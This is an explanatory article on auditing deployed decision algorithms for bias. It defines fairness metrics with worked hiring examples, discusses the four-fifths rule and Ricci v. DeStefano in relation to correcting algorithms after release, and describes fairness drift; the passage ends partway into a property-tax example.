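# Continuous bias detection and correction in deployed algorithms, and what it requires of audits

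## What a bias audit measures

An algorithmic bias audit checks whether a computer system that makes or informs decisions about people treats some groups differently from others. Such systems are common in hiring, consumer finance, housing and criminal justice. A system is deployed once it begins to affect real people. Audits usually compare protected groups, which are groups of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, that discrimination law covers. A system with good overall accuracy can still be biased. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that maximizes a lender's profit but refuses creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect past discrimination in lending.

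An operator can check a system for bias once, before release, or keep measuring and correcting it for as long as it is in use. Either way, someone has to decide what to count, and that choice largely determines what the audit finds.

### Testing, auditing, monitoring and mitigation

A pre-release test, usually done by the developer, runs the system on stored data before it is used to make decisions about people. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* reports that developers of hiring models often compare the rates at which the model selects members of each group. If they find a large difference, they remove the data attributes that contribute to it, rebuild the model and repeat the test until the model passes. Rebuilding the model this way is a form of mitigation, which is any change to the data, model, threshold or procedure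 meant to reduce a measured bias. Each change falls to whoever controls the part being changed. A vendor can retrain the model, and an employer can often change the passing score.

A periodic audit examines a system's past behavior at intervals, typically once a year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who work for the organization, from external auditors, whom the organization hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. Legislators who require periodic audits often want an outsider to do them, as in New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

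Monitoring means measuring the system's behavior continually while it is in use. It needs a steady supply of live data, so the operator's own staff usually do it. The European Union's Digital Services Act divides the work this way for very large online platforms. An independent auditor audits the platform every year, and the platform continuously monitors its own measures against risk.

### The metrics, from one table of counts

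An invented example will serve to define the metrics. An employer uses a screener to decide which applicants go on to an interview. Group A and group B each send 1,000 applicants, and in each group half are qualified, in the sense that they would do the job well if hired. The screener passes 80% of the qualified applicants, which is its true positive rate, and 10% of the unqualified ones, which is its false positive rate. Both groups therefore produce the same counts:

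| Each group at release | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Rejected | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Four of the usual metrics follow directly.

| Metric | Formula | Result at release |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | passed ÷ all applicants in the group | 450 ÷ 1,000 = 45% in each group |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 45% ÷ 45% = 1.00 |
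| Demographic parity | selection rate of A = selection rate of B | 45% = 45%, so it holds |
| Equalized odds | true positive rates equal (qualified passed ÷ all qualified) and false positive rates equal (unqualified passed ÷ all unqualified) | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% and 50 ÷ 500 = 10% in each group, so it holds |

Calibration applies most naturally to systems that output a probability. A system is calibrated for a group if, among the members to whom it gives a score of *s*, the share for whom the outcome is true is also *s*:

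P(qualified, given score *s* and group *g*) = *s*

The screener gives only a pass or a rejection, but each corresponds to a probability of being qualified. Of the 450 people who pass, 400 are qualified, or 89% (this figure is called precision). Of the 550 it rejects, 100 are qualified, or 18%. An employer who reads a pass as an 89% chance of being qualified and a rejection as an 18% chance will be right about both groups. At release, the screener therefore satisfies every definition at once, which is possible only because the two groups contain the same share of qualified people.

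### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose a second employer buys the same screener and recruits in a city where 50% of applicants from group A and 20% of those from group B are qualified. The screener still passes 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones.

| Second employer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Qualified and passed | 400 | 160 |
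| Not qualified and passed | 50 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of passed applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |
| Share of rejected applicants who are qualified | 18% | 5% |

Equalized odds still holds. Demographic parity fails, with an impact ratio of 24 ÷ 45, or 0.53. Calibration fails too, since someone who passes now has a 67% chance of being qualified in group B and an 89% chance in group A.

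The clash with demographic parity follows from simple algebra. Write *p* for the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. The selection rate is then

TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their selection rates is (TPR − FPR) × (*p* of A − *p* of B), which here is 0.70 × 0.30, or 21 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal, or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the screener passes qualified and unqualified people equally often and is useless.

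The employer could insist on equal selection rates, but doing so would violate equalized odds. Passing 450 people from group B, to match group A, would include at least 250 unqualified ones, because the group has only 200 qualified applicants. Group B's false positive rate would then be at least 31%, against 10% in group A. If the employer instead passed only 240 people from group A, to match group B, it would turn away at least 260 of group A's 500 qualified applicants. Group A's true positive rate would then be at most 48%, against 80% in group B.

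Calibration looks easier to repair, since the employer could read a pass as an 89% chance of being qualified in group A and 67% in group B, and a rejection as 18% and 5%. Each score would then be accurate. But qualified applicants would have an average score of 0.75 in group A and 0.54 in group B, so equally qualified people would look less promising in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no choice of scores avoids this. They required calibration in each group, equal average scores across groups for qualified people, and equal average scores across groups for unqualified people. The last two conditions apply equalized odds to scores instead of verdicts.

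The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of unqualified applicants and *y* the average score of qualified ones. Calibration forces the scores in a group to add up to the number of qualified people in it, so, per member of the group,

(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*

For the second employer's group A this gives 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5, and for group B it gives 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.2. If *x* and *y* must be the same in both groups, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Every unqualified applicant would score 0 and every qualified one 1, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, as they were at release, the two equations become one, and an imperfect system can satisfy it.

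So a vendor who reports that the second employer's screener has equal error rates and an applicant who complains that its impact ratio is 0.53 can both be correct. Calling a system unbiased has no definite meaning unless the metric is specified.

The choice of metric depends a good deal on how far one trusts the records of who was qualified. Equalized odds and calibration both assume those records are accurate. If they come from performance reviews that undervalued group B, a screener can reproduce the undervaluation and still score well on both metrics. Selection rates don't depend on the records. Raghavan and Kim count this as an advantage, because a gap in selection rates prompts someone to ask for a justification even where the underlying data are tainted. This independence is also the main weakness of demographic parity, because a screener that picked applicants at random would satisfy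 it.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 left employers unsure which hiring tests were lawful, and federal agencies gave conflicting advice. In 1978 four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An employer whose test had an adverse impact on a group was expected to justify it, normally by validating it, which means showing that the test measures or predicts what the employer uses it for. Validation was costly and only required for tests with an adverse impact, so the agencies needed a way to identify those tests.

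Under the four-fifths rule in the guidelines published by the EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period.

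Software developers have since adopted the 80% figure as a general test of fairness, and some vendors cite it as proof of legal compliance. Raghavan and Kim object that it has never been a legal rule. The legal concept is disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that appears neutral. A plaintiff normally begins with statistics showing that a practice screens out a protected group disproportionately. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Judges mostly rely on tests of statistical significance to assess the plaintiff's initial statistics. The Supreme Court remarked in 1988 that the 80% figure had given courts no more than a rule of thumb, and plaintiffs have won with ratios above it and lost with ratios below it.

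Their other objection is that the ratio is a crude measure, which flags some practices it should not and misses others that deserve a closer look. For example, two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants both have a ratio of 0.67, well under the threshold, even if one has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated bias against men. By a standard test for the difference between two proportions, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 60% of the time at the smaller firm, so its figures are weak evidence of bias. At the larger firm the probability is about 10%, which is more suggestive but still above the conventional 5% cutoff.

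The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. A firm that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75, a gap of five hires per 1,000 Black applicants. A firm that hires 90% and 73% passes with a ratio of 0.81, though its gap is 170 hires per 1,000.

Significance tests address the problem of small numbers, but with enough data even a trivial gap becomes significant. Raghavan and Kim therefore want the size of a gap and its significance read together. Ferrara reaches a similar view on statistical grounds. Auditors who split people by race, sex and age at once soon get very small groups, in which a fixed threshold mostly picks up noise. The same threshold can also miss real disparities in large groups. Ferrara proposes a test that adapts to the size of the group and identifies groups too small to support any finding.

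The guidelines may be rescinded. The Justice Department has concluded that they are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency was aiming for a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Rescission would remove the agency's rule of thumb and its guidance on validation. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact because Congress wrote that liability into the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it.

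### What can be measured before and after release

Which metrics an audit can use depends on when it is done. Before release, a developer normally has a dataset of past employees' outcomes and can compute all the metrics in the tables above. Raghavan and Kim propose that pre-release audits report not only selection rates but also how accurately the model predicts, whether it predicts equally well for each group, and whether people with the same score have the same outcomes regardless of group.

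Most of this can't be measured after release, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The first employer can track the people who pass and are hired, and may eventually find that about 89% of them do well. But it can't tell that the screener rejected 100 qualified applicants in each group, so it can't calculate the true positive rate. It can still measure the selection rate in full.

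An audit of a deployed model has the advantage of using real applicants. A pre-release test depends on the developer's guess about who will apply, and a developer who wants a good result can skew the test, for instance by adding well-qualified members of the group that the model tends to pass over. Even an honest guess holds only for a particular place and time. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model with equal selection rates in New York may not have them in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later, and they conclude that a firm has to re-evaluate the model in every setting where it intends to use it.

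## How an algorithm in use differs from a single exam

An employer that re-evaluates its model may find a gap between groups and want to change the model. Several scholars have doubted that US law always allows this, based on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a Supreme Court decision about a city fire department's promotion exam. Much of their argument therefore depends on how closely an algorithm in daily use resembles that exam.

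### The New Haven exam

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city rarely held such exams, and for two years the results would determine whom it could promote and in what order it would consider them. Its contract with the firefighters' union required a written exam worth 60% of the score and an oral exam worth 40%.

The city paid $100,000 to Industrial/Organizational Solutions (IOS), a company that designs exams for fire and police departments. To find out what the jobs required, IOS staff interviewed officers, rode with them on duty and sent questionnaires to most of those already serving. They deliberately oversampled minority firefighters at each stage. They then wrote 100 multiple-choice questions for each rank from sources the department had approved. Candidates had three months to study and a list of the chapters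 the questions came from.

| Exam | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 1.00 |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | 1.00 |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

Passing was not enough for promotion, because the city charter's "rule of three" required each vacancy to go to one of the three highest scorers still on the list. This left no Black firefighter eligible for any of the 15 jobs then open. The ten candidates eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies were all white, and of the nine eligible for the seven captain vacancies, seven were white and two were Hispanic.

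Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city's Civil Service Board, which had to certify the results before they took effect, held five meetings. The city's lawyer and the mayor's representative argued against certifying. Christopher Hornick, an industrial psychologist who competed with IOS for business, told the board that the disparity was somewhat high but within the range he had seen elsewhere. He suggested certifying the results and changing the process for future exams. The board split 2–2, which left the results uncertified. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, sued the city.

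Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from treating people differently because of race (disparate treatment) or causing an unjustified disparate impact. New Haven argued that it had discarded the results to avoid liability for disparate impact. Two lower courts accepted this argument, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them by five votes to four.

Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion started from the premise that the city had engaged in disparate treatment, because it had rejected the results on the ground that the high scorers were white. A good motive did not change that. The firefighters argued that nothing could excuse disparate treatment, or that at most an actual violation of the disparate impact rule could. The majority thought that employers would then hardly dare to fix anything voluntarily. The city argued that a good-faith belief that it risked liability should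 be enough, but the majority feared that employers would then discard lawful exams at the slightest disparity, which would amount to a quota system. The majority adopted a standard from earlier constitutional cases, under which the employer must have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act.

New Haven did not meet that standard, even though its pass rates were far below the four-fifths line and the plaintiffs conceded that the figures were enough to begin a disparate impact case. The city would have lost such a case only if the exams were also not job-related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. It had little evidence of either, and it had never asked for the technical report on the exams that its contract with IOS provided for.

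One alternative the city pointed to, weighting the written exam at 30% and the oral exam at 70%, would have made two Black candidates eligible for lieutenant and one for captain. But nobody had shown that this weighting would identify good officers equally well, and the majority added that changing the weights after seeing the results could break a separate ban on adjusting test scores by race. The majority decided only what Title VII requires and left open the constitutional question, which Justice Antonin Scalia warned the Court would eventually have to face.

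The opinion's distinction between designing a test and discarding its results matters a great deal for algorithms. An employer may consider how to make a test fair to every racial group "before administering a test or practice." Once the employer has established the process and made its criteria clear, it may not throw out the results because of race without a strong basis in evidence.

### From the exam to the algorithm

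The legal scholar Pauline Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, disputed a reading of this line that would make it hard to correct an algorithm already in use. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six co-authors gave that reading in *Accountable Algorithms*, published the same year. They reasoned that an agency that found a disparate impact in its algorithm and corrected the results would be in New Haven's position and would need the same justification. Users of algorithms, they wrote, "may be legally barred from revising processes" to correct discrimination after the fact. They therefore thought it safest to build nondiscrimination into the initial design, which the Court had expressly allowed.

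Solon Barocas, one of the six, had reached a similar conclusion with Andrew Selbst in 2016. In their view, once an employer starts hiring with a model, it may take corrective action only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact lawsuit. If they are right, monitoring is much less useful, because an employer could find a disparity in the first month and still have to keep using the model until it had enough evidence that it would lose.

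Kroll and co-authors wanted courts and other overseers to be able to check afterwards how an algorithm had reached its decisions, but they were concerned about what the operator could lawfully do about a bad result. They also doubted that an audit of inputs and outputs could explain why a disparity had arisen, and put more trust in technical tools that a designer can build into the system.

Kim's reply begins with those tools, one of which adds randomness to hiring. Suppose a model has learned from biased data to rate women as weak candidates. The employer hires some people the model ranked low, watches how they perform, and updates the model if they do better than predicted. Kim objects that this works only if the employer measures performance fairly. The employer may be measuring physical strength in a job that depends more on manual dexterity. The supervisors who rate new employees may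 be biased, or harassment and a lack of mentors may hold women back. The women hired at random would then get low ratings too, and the update would reinforce the original error.

Random hiring has practical limits as well. Supervisors must not know which employees were hired at random, or their ratings may reflect that knowledge. If the job is highly selective and applicants vary widely, the employer has to hire a large share at random to detect any bias. And if most applicants are unqualified, most random hires will do badly, which again appears to confirm the model.

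Another tool, proposed by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, requires an algorithm to give similar people similar chances of each outcome. The designer has to define similarity, and everyone may agree that it should include leadership. But if managers' ratings of leadership favor men, a man and a woman of equal ability will get different ratings, and the algorithm can meet the requirement while giving the woman a worse chance.

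Kim concludes that bias often arises in workplaces and the measurements people make there, rather than in the code, and that only the actual decisions can reveal whether a system has discriminatory effects. This is convincing, but the biased supervisor who spoils the random-hiring experiment would also spoil any audit based on performance reviews. Kim mainly defends a simple count of whom the system selects from each group. Kim accepts that this count can't explain the gap it finds, but points out that an employer needs to know about a gap before it can look for the cause.

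### People already judged and people still to apply

The rest of the reply concerns what New Haven did wrong. Kim argues that an employer needs a strong basis in evidence only to defend itself after it has acted against someone because of race. In New Haven, the people affected were identifiable and had relied on terms the city had announced. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, told the board that he had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbor to read them onto tape, and that he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day. Another firefighter, Benjamin Vargas, gave up a part-time job to prepare.

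Kim contrasts them with applicants to an imaginary call center that receives thousands of applications a month. An automated tool combines each applicant's answers to an online questionnaire with personal information from data brokers and selects the top 10% for further review. After several months, the employer notices that the tool disproportionately screens out racial minorities. It finds that some inputs are distorting the results without good reason and changes the tool.

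People who apply after the change lose nothing they could reasonably have counted on. They could not have prepared for the old version, because the algorithm is complex and opaque, and they had no reason to think the company would never change its criteria. New Haven had to follow civil service rules and a union contract, whereas a private employer can generally change its criteria freely as long as it does not discriminate. According to Kim, the call center has therefore not committed disparate treatment, and the strong-basis standard does not apply.

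The call center changed its tool because of racial figures, but Kim argues that this alone does not make the change unlawful, because all nine justices rejected the idea that awareness of race is itself discrimination. The majority allowed employers to think about racial fairness when they design a test, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the four dissenters that officials did not engage in disparate treatment merely by being conscious of race. Kim infers that if an employer may consider fairness before it first uses a test, it may do so again before the next use. Otherwise, an employer that could change its criteria for almost any reason would lose this freedom as soon as it learned that the criteria were harming a protected group.

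Much of the disagreement comes from two ways of looking at the same revision. In continuous hiring, every change to the model comes after some applicants have been scored and before others are. Kroll and co-authors were mainly concerned with results the algorithm had already produced, though they also wrote of revising the process. Kim is concerned with applicants it has not yet scored. The Court's wording fits Kim's reading better, since the Court forbade invalidating results and said nothing against using a different exam next time.

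It does not fully settle the question in Kim's favor, however. The majority wrote that the injury arose "in part" from the candidates' expectations, and that their months of study made it more severe. This suggests that their reliance made the wrong worse but was only part of it. A critic could say that the wrong was making a decision because of race, and that the call center did this too. Kim's best answer is that Title VII also requires an adverse action against somebody, and a general change of criteria for future applicants isn't one.

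Kim raises an objection to even that answer in a footnote. An applicant who would have done well under the old algorithm has a lower chance of selection under the new one and might call this an injury. Kim replies that the applicant is assuming the old odds were fair. If they reflected unfair conditions, the applicant has lost an advantage that nobody was entitled to. This reply works when the employer can show that the old input was unjustified, as in the call-center example, but it is weaker when the employer knows only that the selection rates differ.

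### Two later exam cases

Lower courts had applied *Ricci* to changes of this kind before Kim wrote, though in cases about exams, not algorithms. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a white officer had the highest score on a 2006 promotion exam, but no position was open for most of the time the resulting list was valid. The city had meanwhile spent more than a year preparing to revise its methods, partly because minority officers elsewhere had challenged similar exams in court, and it gave a new exam in 2008. A position opened during this process, and the city let the old list expire and filled the job from the new one.

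The officer sued and lost. The federal appeals court for the region said Buffalo objected to the test itself and not to a particular set of results. Even if the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results, adopting a new exam was not a race-based adverse action.

*Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon* (2010) concerned a white firefighter who ranked near the top of a promotion list. The city delayed filling a vacancy while its lawyers considered minority firefighters' complaints about the list. The list expired during the review, and a list from a more recent exam replaced it. He ranked sixteenth on the new list, too low for the next available positions. The trial court found no evidence of discriminatory intent, and the appeals court affirmed. The trial court said employers should be able to examine their own practices without fear that doing so would violate Title VII.

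Both decisions support Kim's distinction between discarding results and changing the next test. The Buffalo case goes a little further, since the plaintiff had taken the earlier exam and come first. But the facts favored the employers. In each city the old list expired, so officials did not have to cancel it. Buffalo also had an expert's opinion that its exam no longer tested what the job required. The officer who sued had chosen not to take the new exam, and the job went to another white man. The cases give less guidance about an employer that changes its model the week after seeing a racial breakdown and has no other evidence of a problem.

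The legal argument does not depend on any special feature of algorithms. An employer can revise an exam before giving it again, and an algorithm can produce a list of winners whom an employer may not simply discard. The lawful cases differ from New Haven because the change takes nothing from people who have already gone through the process.

### What repeated use adds to the evidence

The technical differences between an exam and an algorithm affect how much an employer can learn about bias and how quickly. New Haven's captain exam had eight Black candidates. By the two-proportion test used in the discussion of the four-fifths rule, chance would produce a gap in pass rates as wide as the one between white and Black candidates about 19% of the time. On the lieutenant exam, the figure is about 5% for Black candidates and 1% for Hispanic candidates. These figures are rough because the groups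 are so small, and the city could not collect more data until it held another exam.

A call center can gather evidence much faster. Suppose that 2,000 white and 2,000 Black people apply in one month, and the tool passes 11% of the white applicants and 9% of the Black ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3.5% of the time. The impact ratio is 0.82, just above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but the employer already has a reason to look further. If the gap persists, each later month will make chance a less plausible explanation, provided the tool and the mix of applicants stay much the same.

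A model is also easier to revise and rerun than an exam. IOS could remove a question after the exam, but it could not learn how the candidates would have answered a different question without testing them again. An employer that has kept its applications can run a revised model on all of them and see how the selections would have changed.

Nobody can work out from the code alone everything an algorithm will do, but an investigator can run it, change one feature of an applicant and run it again. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, regard this as a major advantage over human judgment. The three assessors on a New Haven oral panel can't be tested this way, and they may not know why they preferred one candidate to another. The advantage disappears if the employer has not kept the model and its data. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that unregulated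 algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect.

The evidence for validity differs too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008), part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, accepts three kinds of study. A criterion-related study compares people's scores with their job performance. A content study shows that the test covers a representative sample of the work, and a construct study shows that it measures a trait the job requires.

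IOS built its exams from an analysis of the work. This is the usual basis for a content study, which a test maker can finish before anyone is promoted. A criterion-related study needs performance records. New Haven had 15 vacancies, so it would have had few records even years later, whereas an employer that hires every month can check repeatedly whether high scorers still do better than low scorers.

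These records will never cover the applicants the employer rejected, however long it waits. To learn about those applicants, the employer would need other evidence, such as trial hires from among them, but Kim's objections to random hiring would apply to those hires too.

### Exams also need revision

Exams are less static than the comparison can suggest, since a test maker should keep reviewing an exam after validating it. Section 5K of the guidelines, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) lists under the heading "Review of Validity Studies for Currency," allows an employer to rely on a completed study until it is due for review. It sets no fixed interval, and the employer has to consider all the circumstances, including the validation method and any changes in the job or the relevant labor market. Other sections call for employers above a certain size to check for adverse impact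 at least once a year, and describe the validation rules as consistent with the testing profession's standards. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC says that its planned rescission of the guidelines would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them.

Practice can fall well short of this. Kim notes that Buffalo's 2006 exam was based on a 30-year-old job analysis. The city replaced the exam only after an expert said it no longer tested current requirements. An employer with a continuously updated model may do no better if nobody checks whether the outcome the model predicts is still the one that matters.

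Test makers also examine individual questions after people have answered them. In New Haven, IOS reviewed a handful of challenges from candidates and threw out at least one question, giving everyone credit for it. The U.S. Supreme Court mentioned this in the exam's defense, and nobody in the case treated it as discrimination, even though it changed existing results. IOS made the change because of a problem with the question, and the remedy was the same for every candidate. Timing alone therefore does not explain what was wrong with the city's decision to discard the whole exam.

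The IOS vice president told city officials that the racial disparity was in line with earlier promotion exams in the department, but the city's lawyer told the board that earlier exams had not had this kind of result. The majority opinion reports both statements without resolving the conflict. If the city had kept comparable figures from one exam to the next, the board would have known whether the disparity was a long-standing pattern or a sudden change.

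The difference in measurement is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends more on how often an employer makes decisions than on whether software makes them. A city that used an algorithm once to rank 77 candidates for a two-year promotion list would have the same small numbers and long wait as New Haven. A testing company that gave a standard exam to thousands of people every month would have nearly all the call center's advantages, though it could not rerun the candidates through a new version of the exam.

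### When applicants have relied on the rules or already lost

Kim's legal argument is strongest when applicants know almost nothing about the algorithm. But a public agency may publish a points formula, or an employer may announce that a certain certificate will raise an applicant's score. Someone who pays for the certificate and then finds that it no longer counts has a complaint similar to Frank Ricci's. The complaint is stronger if the employer dropped the certificate because it disliked the racial breakdown of the people who held it. Publishing the rules helps outsiders check them, but it also gives applicants a reason to rely on them and leaves the employer less free to change them without notice. An employer can reduce the problem by announcing new rules early and applying them only to people who have had time to prepare.

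Applicants partway through the process are another difficult case. Suppose the call center's tool selects 100 of this month's 1,000 applicants. Before inviting anyone to the next stage, the employer sees the racial breakdown, revises the tool and runs it again on the same 1,000 people. If the new list of 100 includes 20 new people, 20 others have lost their places. The employer could name them, and it replaced them after looking at racial results. They had not studied for months, and the employer may never have told them that they had passed, so their case is weaker than the firefighters'. But it is much closer to the New Haven case than a change that applies only to next month's applicants. The employer could avoid the problem by adding the 20 new people without removing anyone, or by keeping the old tool until the current round is over.

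Changing the tool only for future applicants does nothing for those it has already wrongly rejected. If 1,000 minority applicants apply each month and the faulty tool passes 6% of them when a sound one would pass 10%, then 40 people a month wrongly miss the next stage. After five months that is 200 people, most of whom will never learn why they were rejected. A call center that is always hiring can invite them to apply again, or score their old applications with the new tool when more jobs open, without taking a place from anyone it has already selected. A lender or a court may have no comparable remedy for a borrower who could not buy a house or a defendant who spent months in jail.

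In this respect, New Haven's slow procedure was safer than many automated ones. The exam results had no effect until the board certified them, so officials could examine the disparity before anyone gained or lost a promotion. A screener that rejects applicants as soon as they apply leaves no time for that review, and by the time its owner has enough data to detect a bias, the bias has already affected the people in the data. Kim, who defends later correction, still calls nondiscriminatory design "by far the preferable practice."

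## How a system that passed its test becomes unfair

Careful design lowers the risk of bias but can't remove it, because the gap between two groups can change after release even if nobody touches the system. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, called this fairness drift and defined it as performance that drifts differently across groups. The term also fits metrics that don't measure performance, such as the impact ratio. The gap may narrow as well as widen, and it can change because the outcome becomes more or less common in one group, different people encounter the system, the operator updates the model, or the system's own decisions alter the data it later receives.

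### When fewer applicants in one group are qualified

At release, the first employer's screener passed 45% of each group. Suppose a rival firm then opens nearby and hires many of the qualified job seekers in group B. Group B still sends 1,000 applicants, but only 30% of them are qualified, down from 50%. The screener still passes 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, and group A has not changed.

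| Group B | At release | After the rival opens |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Qualified and passed | 400 | 240 |
| Not qualified and passed | 50 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |
| Impact ratio (group A's rate is 45%) | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of passed applicants who are qualified | 89% | 77% |
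| Share of rejected applicants who are qualified | 18% | 9% |

Equalized odds still holds, but demographic parity fails. A pass is also now weaker evidence of being qualified in group B, where 77% of those who pass are qualified, compared with 89% in group A. The impact ratio drops below four-fifths once group B's qualified share falls below about 37%.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that this pattern is general. They assume that the qualified members of each group look the same to the system as before, and that the unqualified members do too, so that only the proportions change. With X for the features the system receives, Y for the outcome and A for the group, the assumption is that

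P(X | Y, A) stays the same, while P(Y | A) may change.

The system decides from a person's features and group alone. If the qualified members of a group have the same mix of features as before, the same share of them will pass, and likewise for the unqualified members. Every group then keeps its true and false positive rates, so a system that satisfied equalized odds at release still does. Unequal error rates also persist, so a screener that passed 80% of qualified applicants in one group and 60% in another would continue to do so.

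Selection rates have no such protection, since a group's rate rises or falls in a straight line with its qualified share *p*. Asiaee and Aryan show that demographic parity can hold both before and after a change in *p* only if the system is useless, with TPR equal to FPR in both groups, or if

(change in *p* of A) × (TPR − FPR of A) = (change in *p* of B) × (TPR − FPR of B)

TPR − FPR is 0.70 in both of the screener's groups, so parity holds only if both qualified shares change by the same number of percentage points. A recession that cut both from 50% to 30% would leave the impact ratio at 1.00. The share of passed applicants who are qualified also depends on *p*, but nonlinearly, and can change quickly when *p* is close to zero.

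In simulated data that satisfied the assumption, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 as the shift grew, while the gap in selection rates rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. Asiaee and Aryan also resampled a standard census dataset to produce the shift they wanted. Because they constructed most of the shifts themselves, the experiments confirm the algebra but are weak evidence about how real populations change.

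As with the second employer, whether the system appears to have become less fair depends on the metric. An employer that tracked only error rates would see no change, while one that tracked only selection rates would see a sharp deterioration, even though the system works exactly as it did at release.

### When the applicants look different

The assumption would fail if the rival firm hired the people with the strongest résumés. The qualified applicants left in group B would have weaker résumés, and the screener would pass fewer than 80% of them.

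The screener would also fail if the applicants were just as qualified as before but their records changed. Suppose it gives credit for a certain certificate, and the colleges that most of group B attend replace that certificate with a new one the screener doesn't recognize. Half of group B's applicants are still qualified, but the screener now passes only 52% of those qualified applicants. Its selection rate for the group is again 31%.

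| Group B | Fewer qualified applicants | Unrecognized certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified share | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 31% | 31% |
| Impact ratio | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Qualified applicants rejected, per 1,000 | 60 | 240 |
| Share of passed applicants who are qualified | 77% | 84% |

The second case is much worse for group B, and equalized odds fails too. But an employer that counts only passes and rejections can't tell the two cases apart. Asiaee and Aryan show that, under their assumption, an operator can work out the new qualified share without waiting to see how anyone performs. For the screener, the calculation is (0.31 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 30%. In the certificate case it would also give 30%, and the employer would wrongly conclude that group B's applicants had become less qualified.

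Sometimes the operator deliberately changes which people the model is used on. Davis, Walsh and Matheny describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began using the model on a much broader set of patients, and the figure rose to 136. Among patients like those it had covered before, the figure was still about 22. This was a change in accuracy, and the hospital did not report results by race or sex. But if the added patients had come mainly from one group, that group would have received far more false alarms for each true case, even though the model was the same.

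### When prices move and assessed values do not

Some systems set a value and leave it in force for years. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied one in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county assessor estimates the market value of every home, and the owner's property tax depends on that estimate. The assessor revalues one third of the county each year, so an estimate normally lasts three years.

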